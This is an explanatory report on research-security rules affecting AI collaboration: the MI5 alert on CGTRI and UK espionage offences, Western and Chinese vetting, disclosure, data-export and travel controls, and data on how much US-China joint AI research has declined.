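Export controls and sanctions lists govern what researchers may send abroad and whom they may deal with. Research-security rules cover who funds a project, who else employs the people working on it, and who may enter the country to join it. In Britain, a scientist may now face prosecution for taking money from a prohibited source.

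### MI5's alert of September 2026

MI5's alert of 30 September 2026 about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) was the first it had published independently. MI5 said the institute, part of a state-owned conglomerate, had "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) and funded research to help the ministry spy. The 100 or more academics linked to Britain had worked on AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file).

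A scientist could join such a project without suspecting anything. A method for hiding data in a picture can carry a spy's message, but companies use closely related methods to put invisible watermarks in AI-generated images. MI5 accepted that many academics had acted in good faith because the institute had obscured its links to the ministry. Some may not even have known that it was paying, according to Stan's *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (2026). Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) went further, describing all 100 or more academics as having contributed "unknowingly".

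China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026) relays a Guardian report that MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence, and that some of the academics received Chinese honours as well as research money. MI5 has not published that evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. But the alert is more useful than the warnings of 2023 because it names an organisation that universities can look for in their contracts.

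China's embassy denied the allegations, lodged a formal protest and urged British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation between the two countries. In the remarks quoted in *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*, the embassy did not explain what the institute does or who funds it.

MI5 advised universities to review any work with the institute immediately. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to the heads of all British universities asking them to make sure their staff "end all arrangements" with it, ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reported.

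### What a researcher "ought reasonably" to know

MI5 pointed academics to two offences. Under section 3 of the *National Security Act 2023*, people commit a crime if they know, or "ought reasonably to know" given what else they know, that their conduct is likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service in its "UK-related activities". They need not intend to help. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

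Section 17 of the *National Security Act 2023* makes it an offence to obtain, accept or keep a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service if the recipient knows, or ought reasonably to know, the source. The maximum sentence is again 14 years, or 10 for agreeing to accept a benefit, according to *Obtaining etc material benefits from a foreign intelligence service*. Fair payment for goods or services is exempt unless supplying them was a crime. Whether a research grant is lawful may therefore depend on whether the research broke section 3.

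The alert makes both offences easier to prove. Before it, a prosecutor would have had to show that an academic should have recognised the institute's concealed links to the MSS. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) argues that anyone whose research the institute supports can now be said to have reason to know about those links.

That is slightly too sweeping, because the legal test starts from what the accused actually knew. A computer scientist who has read the alert and knows that CGTRI pays for her project would struggle to claim she didn't know. A colleague who has read the same alert but believes that his Chinese co-author's money comes from a provincial science fund is much safer, unless he has ignored obvious signs that the fund is a cover. A university that passes on Jarvis's letter gives its staff the knowledge a prosecutor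 would need them to have.

Prosecutors would also have to connect the research to the ministry's UK-related activities, which the act defines as activities in the UK, or activities elsewhere that are prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests. A better way to hide messages might help Chinese officers anywhere in the world, so a jury would want to know how it related to the UK.

Some lawyers still think section 3 is too broad. They raised the point after police arrested three men on 4 March 2026 in an investigation relating to China and later released them on bail. The New Statesman (2026) called the offence "broad, fairly elastic" and noted that the accused need not have had any contact with the intelligence service. *The curious section 3 of the new National Security Act*, a legal commentary, warned that such drafting may suit prosecutors at the expense of clarity and free expression. Parliament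 had a reason for wanting a wide offence, since the older law's requirement of an "enemy" later led to the collapse of the case against Christopher Cash and Christopher Berry.

A 2026 bill would go further and make it a crime to take a material benefit from any body the government has designated. *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026), by the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, describes this as a way to stop a hostile state's proxies early, and examines the risk to humanitarian agencies that deal with designated bodies. If ministers designated CGTRI, prosecutors would presumably no longer have to prove that it was acting for the MSS. Designation would also give academics an official list to consult.

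### Finding out who is paying

Universities can act on MI5's warning only if they can recognise CGTRI's funding. The institute's name is sometimes translated as the China Academy of General Technology, so a search for one English name may miss the other. CGTRI may also fund joint research indirectly. For instance, it could give a grant to a Chinese university, where a professor then invites a British colleague to help with the experiments. The British university might have no contract with CGTRI and receive no money from it.

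MI5 advised academics working with Chinese universities to make sure that CGTRI is not the ultimate source of funding. Wonkhe points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that tracing a foreign partner's funders is very hard. A 2023 law on free speech in universities would have the English regulator monitor overseas funding, but the government has not brought that part into force, and it does not deal with espionage.

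MI5 had first tried less public methods. In April 2024 Ken McCallum and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre briefed 24 leading universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, about states covertly acquiring British research (Ward (2024)). The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, announced a consultation on further protection, according to The Record's *British intelligence moves to protect research universities from espionage*.

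In February 2026, the agencies held a closed briefing for leaders from more than 70 universities. This time they discussed influence as well as theft, including attempts by hostile states to shape research and teaching. They also warned of approaches to staff and students through LinkedIn and offers of money. The Independent reported that the government would spend £3 million on a package of support, roughly £43,000 for each of 70 universities, which is less than the cost of employing one experienced investigator for a year. The package included a secure portal for reporting suspicious approaches and a new advisory service.

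Wonkhe concludes from the public alert that private talks with university leaders had not worked well enough. MI5 may also have wanted publicity because a private briefing of vice-chancellors does little to establish what an ordinary lecturer ought to know.

### Vetting foreign researchers before they arrive

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, including computer science and AI, to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt, but Chinese citizens are not. Applicants describe their background and planned research, and officials judge whether the knowledge could help a foreign weapons programme.

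The UK government created the Academic Technology Approval Scheme in 2007 to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It extended the scheme to advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and to researchers, as well as students, in 2021. The Guardian reported that refusals rose from 128 in 2020 to 1,104 in 2022. Much of that increase probably reflects the wider rules, so it does not show that the number of dangerous applicants rose.

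Delays can do as much damage as refusals. The Russell Group, which represents 24 research-intensive British universities, told MPs that large UK companies had withdrawn from joint projects while foreign doctoral researchers waited for clearance. The scheme vets only people who come to Britain, so it cannot stop a British professor from working by email with a partner in China.

The UK government can stop a transfer of technology under a separate law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021. It first blocked a deal under the Act in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. Ministers said the technology could help build military capabilities. An order like this applies to a single deal and doesn't affect the university's other Chinese partnerships.

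The United States relies more on where a person has studied or worked. Presidential Proclamation 10043, issued in May 2020, bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt. The government has not published a full list of the organisations, so an applicant may not know that a previous university disqualifies them until a consular officer refuses the visa. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year.

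President Biden kept the proclamation, and it has no expiry date. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or studying in critical fields. That August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, more than twice the number then in the country. A student choosing a doctoral programme of five years or more could not rely on either statement.

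### What American grant applicants must declare

American funding agencies rely heavily on disclosure. A 2021 presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, required them to standardise what applicants report. Scientists must now list their positions, paid or unpaid, and any other support for their research, whether domestic or foreign. Support can include laboratory space or a student whose salary someone else pays. The agencies use this information to look for conflicts, such as when a full-time professor has also promised to work half the year for a university in China.

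The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 prohibits applicants for federal research funding from belonging to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" and requires them to certify that they do not. The term broadly means a scheme linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that imposes objectionable conditions, such as handing over intellectual property or hiding the arrangement from the scientist's main employer. The act protects ordinary activities such as publishing papers and speaking at open conferences. Since late 2025 the National Science Foundation has also required applicants to complete research-security training.

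American universities must report to the Department of Education any foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more. Those with National Science Foundation grants must also report support of $50,000 or more from the four countries of concern.

These rules are clearer than those in force during the China Initiative, when prosecutors charged the engineer Gang Chen with hiding ties he had not been required to disclose. Disclosure also lets a scientist keep a foreign position that the university and the funder consider harmless. But scientists can disclose only what they know, so an American who was unknowingly dealing with Chinese intelligence, like the academics MI5 described, could fill in every form honestly without revealing the connection.

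### Canada's list and Europe's guidance

Since May 2024, Canada's main federal research funders have refused grants for projects that would advance a listed sensitive technology if anyone working on the project is currently affiliated with a listed organisation or receives support from one. The first list named 103 organisations, of which 85 were Chinese, 12 Iranian and 6 Russian. AI is one of the sensitive technologies, but the rule covers research that advances AI, not the use of existing tools, so a biologist who counts seals with an off-the-shelf image classifier should be unaffected.

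Unlike Chinese applicants for American visas, Canadian applicants can check both lists before they start. A scientist who leaves a listed university becomes eligible again. The list of institutions is crude, however, because it treats everyone at a large university alike. It also offers little protection against a body like CGTRI until someone exposes it.

In the European Union, national governments control most research policy, so the Council's May 2024 recommendation on research security is not binding. The Council asks governments to set up advisory services and funders to have applicants assess the risks of sensitive projects. The recommendation does not single out China. A German and a Spanish university can therefore follow the same European guidance and reach different decisions about the same Chinese partner.

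The EU has firmer control over Horizon Europe, its research programme of about €95 billion. Chinese organisations usually have to fund their own participation. Since 2023 they have been ineligible for "innovation actions", the projects closest to the market, which build and test prototypes. The rules also let the Commission restrict a call for proposals to protect the EU's security, and the plans for 2026 and 2027 extended the limits on China in sensitive fields. These limits also affect British universities, because Britain rejoined the programme in 2024.

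### A screening example with invented numbers

Any check on researchers will miss some agents and flag some innocent people. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 10 of 10,000 researchers are agents, and that a check catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would catch 9 agents, miss 1, and flag about 200 innocent people.

The check catches 9 of the 10 agents. It also flags 2% of the other 9,990 researchers, or about 200 people. Only about 4% of the people it flags (9 of about 209) are therefore agents. Innocent researchers outnumber agents by so much that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

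One remedy is to check the 209 again using different evidence. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it will flag about 8 agents and 4 innocent people. Another is to start with a narrower group. If intelligence identified 200 researchers with an undisclosed funder, including 8 of the agents, the original check would flag about 7 agents and 4 innocent people.

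| Method | Agents flagged | Innocent people flagged | Agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 10,000 once | 9 | 200 | 1 |
| Check all 10,000, then recheck those flagged | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Check only the 200 with a specific warning sign | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Broad checks therefore find slightly more agents, but they do a lot of harm if people who are flagged lose a visa or a job. They are easier to defend when a flag leads only to a phone call or a request for another document. A government with good intelligence can justify harsher measures against a small group, because a much larger share of the people affected will be agents.

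Nationality is a poor substitute for such intelligence. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 are Chinese citizens and all ten agents are among them, the assumption most favourable to checking by nationality. Checking only those 3,000 would still flag about 60 innocent people along with the 9 agents. In reality, it would also miss any agent with a different passport.

The example also concerns people who know they are agents, and most of the academics in MI5's alert may not have been agents in any ordinary sense. Vetting their characters would have found nothing wrong, so somebody had to investigate the funder.

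### The argument over stricter rules

The best argument for research-security rules is that individual scientists lack both the information and the incentive to protect the public. A professor who accepts a good offer from a Chinese laboratory gets a paper and funding, while the country bears any damage to its security. The professor usually does not know who is behind the laboratory, though an intelligence agency may. Academics deciding for themselves would not have exposed CGTRI.

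John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, is the most forceful advocate of stricter measures in the United States. The committee's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) defends such measures, including the proposed Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, drawing on the committee's investigations, federal enforcement actions and inspectors' findings. In 2025 the committee counted about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that came from Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry.

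Those figures are good reason to ask why the Pentagon was helping to pay for the work. They do not show theft, because the researchers published the papers openly and the Americans presumably learned from their partners too. Collaborators can still pass on know-how that is not in the papers. The committee's concern is therefore reasonable for work with a defence laboratory, but much weaker for work with a Chinese university hospital.

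Moolenaar had sought a much broader rule in 2025. His SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with a wide range of Chinese institutions. Congress left it out of that year's final defence bill after universities and hundreds of scientists objected.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, made the opposing case in a 2019 report for the National Science Foundation. It took hidden foreign ties seriously, but thought universities and funders could deal with many of them as breaches of research integrity. It also urged the government to keep a 1985 policy under which fundamental research stays open unless the government classifies it. This approach suits most university AI research, which scientists intend to publish. It helps less when a funder is secret, because the funder's partners may not have knowingly broken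 any rule.

British critics complain mainly about how the system works. The Russell Group says the rules are deterring academics from working with China because of the amount of paperwork, "not because of an objective assessment of security risk". RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that universities are bearing the costs of a national-security task with ambiguous guidance. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) describes a report that found academics were critical of the tighter measures.

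*Science and security*, from the higher-education think tank HEPI, adds that avoiding China has its own risks. British scientists in many fields told the research organisation RAND Europe that they valued their Chinese colleagues' expertise and rigour. The Russell Group cites batteries, where Chinese researchers produced 68% of the most highly cited papers between 2019 and 2023. A country that cuts itself off from such work may protect a few secrets but fall behind in the field.

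The Russell Group has a financial interest in the issue because its universities depend on fees from more than 100,000 Chinese students, who make up 42% of their international students. But MPs who want to put parts of the economy off limits to Chinese trade and investment take a similar view of the delays. They said that the research-security system "lacks agility and speed" and forces cautious universities to give up potentially valuable collaborations, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026). Their report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026), calls for more resources for research security to help keep sensitive technology from reaching China.

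The two groups therefore want some of the same things. Universities have asked for quicker decisions, an explanation when the government blocks a project, and a dedicated fund like Canada's to pay for checks on partners. They have also asked the government to declassify more examples. The September alert partly met the last request by naming a funder and giving a reason to avoid it, but it came too late for academics who had already worked on the funder's projects.

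## How do China's security laws limit cooperation?

China's Counter-Espionage Law gives researchers no name or list to check, whereas British academics can at least search their contracts for the institute that MI5 named. According to China Justice Observer's *China Revises Counter-Espionage Law* (2023), the legislature revised the law in April 2023, for the first time since 2014, and the new version took effect on 1 July. Other rules limit the data and technology that may leave China, and a regulation in force since September 2026 widens the grounds for stopping people at the border.

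### What changed in the Counter-Espionage Law

The National People's Congress text adds a broad clause on data "related to national security or interests". The old law covered state secrets and intelligence, and the wider category now has the same protection as state secrets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials classify state secrets and normally mark them, but nobody has to mark data in the new category.

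The revision also made it espionage for a spy agency or its helpers to hack a state body or important computer network. Some of the powers that alarmed foreigners existed before the revision, which widened most of them.

| Subject | 2014 law | Since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected information | State secrets and intelligence | Also other data and documents "related to national security or interests" |
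| Devices | Officers could inspect communications equipment | Officers can inspect any electronic equipment and the programs on it |
| Records | Officers could take relevant files and materials | The power expressly covers data |
| Leaving China | No exit bans in this law, though a 2012 law allowed them | The MSS can stop citizens who might harm national security abroad, and provincial offices can stop any suspect, including a foreigner |
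| Reporting | People must report espionage they discover | The same duty, and the authorities must publish hotlines and protect informants |

An officer who wants to inspect a laptop needs approval from the head of a city-level state security office, not a judge. The agency can punish espionage that "does not constitute a crime" with up to 15 days' detention and a fine of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). For serious espionage, courts can impose life imprisonment or death (Hong Kong Free Press, *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect*, 2023).

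The revision also added some safeguards. At least two officers must carry out each search, show their papers, and record important searches on video. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, says the earlier rules lacked rigorous standards for fair enforcement.

The reporting duty can strain joint projects. A Chinese doctoral student who discovers that a foreign colleague is spying must report it, and must answer truthfully if officers ask about the colleague's work. So a foreign professor cannot promise interviewees in China that her local assistant will keep their names confidential.

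### A dataset nobody has classified

Suppose a Canadian and a Chinese computer scientist want to estimate how much computing power Chinese universities have. They collect 3,000 tender notices for AI servers from public websites. Each notice is harmless on its own, but sorting them into a table by laboratory might reveal that a university with military contracts has bought an unusually large cluster. The MSS has warned about scattered public information, so its officers might well consider the table related to national security.

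The two researchers would have a reasonable defence. The law forbids "stealing, spying out, illegally purchasing or providing" such data, and they only copied public notices. But the law does not explain what makes it illegal to provide data that nobody has classified. When a case may involve a crime, secrecy officials decide under Article 38 whether something is a state secret or intelligence. The law has no such procedure for the broader category, and it gives researchers no way to ask for a ruling before they start work. The Chinese partner would probably remove the universities' names or abandon the project, even if a court might have found the work legal.

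The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think-tank papers based on publicly available Chinese sources had helped persuade Beijing to limit foreign access to data.

### The raids on consultancies

In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors and prospective partners, and detained five Chinese employees. In April police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain & Company, an American management consultancy. In May state television showed officers searching offices of Capvision, a consultancy that puts investors in touch with paid experts. The broadcast said one of those experts, a researcher at a state-owned company, had been sentenced to six years in prison for passing on state secrets and intelligence.

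The Capvision case was probably the most worrying for scientists, because firms like Capvision pay academics and engineers to talk about their fields. A conversation about chip production can be ordinary market research or a leak, depending on what the expert says.

The raids took place before the revised law came into force, although they are often treated as its first use. The only penalty that the authorities publicised against Mintz was a fine of about $1.5 million, which Beijing's statistics bureau imposed for conducting surveys without approval rather than for spying. The five employees were free by March 2025, two years after the raid. Greitens describes the law as part of a wider campaign that included detentions at foreign firms and reduced access to data for market research and academic study.

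Chinese officials sent foreign companies mixed messages. While Premier Li Qiang was telling an international forum that China was open for business, the Ministry of State Security posted a warning about spying by foreign consultancies. The head of the American Chamber of Commerce in China said in 2023 that its members were asking who would be next.

### Scholars in detention

On 3 June 2026 Min Zin, an American citizen born in Myanmar, disappeared after travelling to a conference in Kunming, China. He was a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, and had founded a think tank that studied China's dealings with Myanmar, including the trade in rare earths. *US scholar with history of activism in Myanmar arrested in China* (Wu, 2026) reports that he had visited China several times and that his think tank held regular exchanges with Chinese think tanks.

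Nine days later the foreign ministry confirmed he was in criminal detention on suspicion of spying, according to CNA's *China arrests US scholar of Myanmar on suspicion of spying* (2026). The US government says China is holding him improperly. Beijing rejected this in August and said he was suspected of breaking Chinese law, but other scholars cannot tell from that statement which activity was the problem.

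Chinese academics employed abroad have also been arrested. Yuan Keqin, a historian who taught at a Japanese university, went home for a family funeral in 2019, and in January 2024 a Chinese court sentenced him to six years in prison for spying. Neither man worked on AI, but their cases matter to AI researchers because an invitation from a Chinese institution evidently does not guarantee that the security services approve of the visitor.

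### Data, theses and algorithms

In March 2023, China's largest academic database, CNKI, told foreign libraries that from 1 April it would suspend access to some of its collections, including dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data. CNKI cited rules on security checks for data leaving the country that took effect in September 2022. Libraries in San Diego, Berlin and Kyoto passed the notice on to their readers. Journal articles remained available, but dissertations often contain details of methods and failed experiments that articles leave out.

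China has since relaxed its data-export rules for some joint projects. Since March 2024, researchers have been able to send data from academic cooperation out of China without a security assessment if it contains no personal information or "important data". They can assume that data is not "important" unless the authorities have told them or announced publicly that it is. These rules are much clearer than the Counter-Espionage Law, but following them does not guarantee that the MSS will see no security problem.

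Personal information remains harder to share, which affects AI projects that use faces, voices or medical records. According to Xinhua's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025), rules issued in October 2025 require organisations sending it abroad to notify the people concerned and obtain their separate consent. This would be nearly impossible for a laboratory that had scraped a million photographs from the internet.

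The regulator was also investigating whether the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, according to a September 2026 Gizmodo report cited by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. It is apparently concerned about the queries these companies sent to Claude, whereas the American complaint is that they took Claude's answers.

Since 2020 China's list of restricted technology exports has included some AI methods, such as recommending content based on personal data, and companies need a licence to transfer them abroad. In April 2026 the government blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. It had barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation, the Financial Times reported.

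Supply chain regulations issued the same month brought export controls and China's countermeasures against foreign sanctions into one framework. They can also apply to commercial decisions that affect supply chains, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026). A multinational that drops a Chinese supplier to satisfy the US government may therefore have to justify the decision to Chinese authorities.

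### Engineers who need permission to travel

In 2025 Chinese officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not forbid it, according to the Wall Street Journal. Some engineers at private companies already had to report foreign trips. By May 2026 certain people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any overseas travel, according to *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint. Officials chose these people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer.

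In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk said the restrictions were not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether they covered every restricted person's family. Bloomberg's accounts are detailed and consistent, but they rely on unnamed people and do not show how many people are affected or how often officials refuse a request. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May.

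Article 4 of China's new border regulation (State Council, 2026) lets government departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for this ban, although bans for some other offences last between six months and three years.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that the authorities cannot use this provision against people merely because of their job or employer. It therefore does not explain the travel approvals Bloomberg described, which apply to people who have not been accused of breaking a rule. The Counter-Espionage Law is a better explanation, because it lets the MSS stop citizens from leaving if they "may" cause harm once abroad. Employers' own rules could be another basis, since many state bodies already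 hold senior employees' passports. Bloomberg did not say which basis the officials were relying on.

The regulation can affect ordinary cooperation even when everyone is free to travel. Song and Guan advise technology companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or a conversation abroad could transfer controlled technology. They recommend that companies decide before a trip what the traveller may discuss, and keep a record. They also suggest a legal review when a former employee joins a research project with foreigners. An engineer who follows this advice can still present a published paper in Sydney, but may have to avoid a co-author's questions about how the model was trained.

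Chinese companies still publish powerful models that anyone can download, so the travel limits are probably meant to keep engineers' know-how in the country. They could backfire. Bloomberg noted that ambitious engineers may go abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict.

### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials present these laws as a response to real spying. Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, called the Counter-Espionage Law an answer to "the needs of the anti-espionage struggle under the new situation". A year after the revised law took effect, the state-run Global Times called the revision "an urgent necessity" and said it had helped to stop several foreign operations, including one by Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6 (Liu, 2024, *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision*). Chinese officials have reason to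 worry about spying. Greitens notes that the authorities reportedly broke up a large network of American informants shortly before Xi Jinping took power, and that some worked inside the MSS.

In December 2023 the ministry published two WeChat posts defending the law against claims that it hurt business. They were its first posts there in English as well as Chinese, so it was evidently trying to reassure foreigners. China's internet regulator also offered reassurance in September 2026, saying that the border rules targeted illegal cross-border activity and not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News.

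Critics object more to the wording of the rules than to their aim. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), he told AFP that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how China used the border rules. Some people in China were also worried. In *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), one Beijing resident said he had felt no panic until posts about the September deadline filled his social media.

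### How different are Western rules?

Some of the Chinese provisions have close Western counterparts. Chinese export law covers giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside China, much like the American rule on deemed exports. British port officers can examine a traveller's devices for hostile state activity without suspecting the traveller. Britain's National Security Act refers to the country's "safety or interests", a phrase almost as broad as the Chinese one.

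But British law, unlike Chinese law, makes obtaining protected information an offence only if there is a link to a foreign power and the information is restricted or could reasonably be expected to be. China's travel limits have no real Western equivalent. Western governments impose travel rules on people with access to official secrets, but the United States and Britain do not generally require engineers at private AI companies to get permission to travel abroad.

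Chinese and Western security rules differ most in what happens when someone disputes a decision. An American judge threw out the espionage counts against Linwei Ding in a public ruling. In 2021 another judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company, and the Pentagon then took Xiaomi off the list. Western review also has gaps, since a Chinese student who is refused a visa by an American consulate can rarely challenge the refusal in court.

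Chinese law allows appeals. Someone punished under the Counter-Espionage Law has 60 days to ask for an official review and can then sue within 15 days, although the law makes the ministry's decision to deport a foreigner final. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and normally hear cases involving state secrets in closed session. The new border regulation requires officials to give written reasons for an exit ban and explain how to contest it, but they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security, so an AI engineer might learn of the ban only at the airport.

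## Has joint AI research declined?

China was still the United States' main foreign partner in AI research in 2024, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025). But joint work has not kept pace with the field's rapid growth, and by some measures it has fallen. Published figures disagree partly because analysts count different things and divide them by different totals.

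### More joint papers, but a smaller share

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, published in January 2026, counted the papers at the NeurIPS conference that had authors at both American and Chinese institutions.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NeurIPS papers | 4,497 | 5,290 | Up 18% |
| Joint US-China papers | 134 | 141 | Up 5% |
| Joint papers as a share of all papers | 3.0% | 2.7% | Down 0.3 percentage points |

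The number of joint papers at the 2025 conference rose by 5%, but their share of all papers fell by about a tenth. If the share had stayed the same, there would have been about 158 joint papers, 17 more than there were.

Neither change is large enough to mean much. If every paper in both years had the same 2.8% chance of being a joint one, luck alone would still produce a gap this wide about a third of the time. WIRED reasonably described the level of collaboration as fairly constant.

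The reporter used Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to search the author lists for American and Chinese institutions, then checked as many results as possible by hand. Such a search can miss an institution with an unusual name or assign it to the wrong country. The 2025 papers came out before the conference's sanctions dispute and the distillation accusations of 2026, so they cannot show the effect of either.

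### What the larger studies measured

Several studies cover more papers over longer periods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Web of Science, a commercial database of scholarly papers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses OpenAlex, a free one. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, tracks many technologies and published its results in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (The Strategist, November 2025). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares branches of AI such as computer vision and language processing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is the latest edition of a widely used annual survey.

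| Source | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | 2024–2025 | 9,787 NeurIPS papers | Joint US-China papers rose from 134 to 141, but their share fell |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2000–2025 | 1.4 million AI publications | International collaboration peaked in 2017–2021, and "strategic bifurcation" followed from 2022 |
| Gallo and colleagues | 2000–2021 for the US-China trend | About 2 million AI papers | Joint US-China papers increased, but by less than the two countries' output would predict |
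| The Strategist | 2005–2024 | More than 7 million papers on 74 technologies | US-China collaboration peaked in 2019 |
| Li and colleagues | 2000–2024 | 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences | Patterns of collaboration differ between branches of AI |
| Stanford HAI | 2013–2024 | AI publications, about 258,000 of them in 2024 | China publishes the most; the publications section has no US-China joint count |

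The two peaks are compatible, since 2019 falls within Zhang and colleagues' peak period. But ASPI's figures cover much more than AI, so they cannot show that joint AI papers began to fall in 2019.

ASPI also found that Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by the time of its report. *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*, a Bloomberg story by Kan and Meghjani, gave the earlier figure as "over half". Because this is a share of China's international work, not of all Chinese research, it can fall simply because China finds other partners, and Chinese researchers have built closer ties with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

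The fall in volume since 2019 is better evidence of an actual decline, because new partners cannot explain it. However, ASPI gave more weight to a paper by one American and one Chinese author than to a paper by the same two people and three Germans. If research teams have grown larger and more international, this measure could fall somewhat even when the number of joint papers does not.

Gallo and colleagues asked whether American and Chinese researchers work together as much as expected given the size of the two countries' research. For each year, they built versions of the world's collaboration network that kept each country's number of collaborations and partner countries roughly the same but randomized who its partners were. They then compared the real number of US-China papers with the number in the randomized networks.

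Between 2000 and 2021, AI research collaboration between the United States and China fell increasingly short of the level their size would suggest. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern, and two alternative calculations supported the result. The two countries can therefore be the world's most productive pair and still collaborate less than expected. The gap was widening long before 2023, when China and Western governments began making unusually public accusations of spying against each other.

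The findings of Li and colleagues are a reason not to treat AI as a single field. They found, for example, that collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning, while companies strongly drove research on web search. The study mainly compares subfields rather than pairs of countries, so it does not settle whether joint US-China research declined.

### When AI seemed to be an exception

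Earlier findings were more encouraging. In 2022 Stanford HAI reported that American and Chinese researchers wrote 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. Researchers in the United States and Britain, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560 together.

Feng pointed out in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* that the 2021 figure was already down from more than 10,000 the year before. But ETO, a research group that publishes data on emerging technologies, used a different collection of papers and found a rise of about 3% between the same two years. Japanese government analysts had just reported that joint US-China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, so ETO suggested that AI was an exception to the overall decline.

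That reading was fair at the time, but it no longer holds up well. ETO itself noted that joint AI work was growing more slowly than before while the field boomed. Zhang and colleagues' data run four years longer and show the research network splitting from 2022. Gallo and colleagues found fewer joint AI papers than expected, even in years when their number was rising.

### How a share can fall without anyone leaving

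China's output of AI papers has grown so fast that it distorts many of the comparisons. Its share of the world total rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025).

Suppose the United States and China each publish 1,000 papers a year, including 100 they write together. Some years later, China publishes 4,000 a year, the United States still publishes 1,000, and they still write 100 together.

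| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 100 | 100 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 10% | 10% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 2.5% |
| Joint papers as a share of all papers from either country | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Joint papers divided by the geometric mean of the two outputs | 10% | 5% |

The last row is a simplified version of ASPI's "collaboration intensity". The geometric mean is the square root of the two countries' outputs multiplied together, here √(1,000 × 4,000) = 2,000. ASPI chose it so that the larger country would not dominate the result, but its measure still halves in this example even though no collaborations have ended.

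Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, based their measure of distance between countries on the ratio in the fourth row. They found that, across the sciences, the United States and China rapidly moved closer and then began to move apart. China's growth may also explain some of the later separation.

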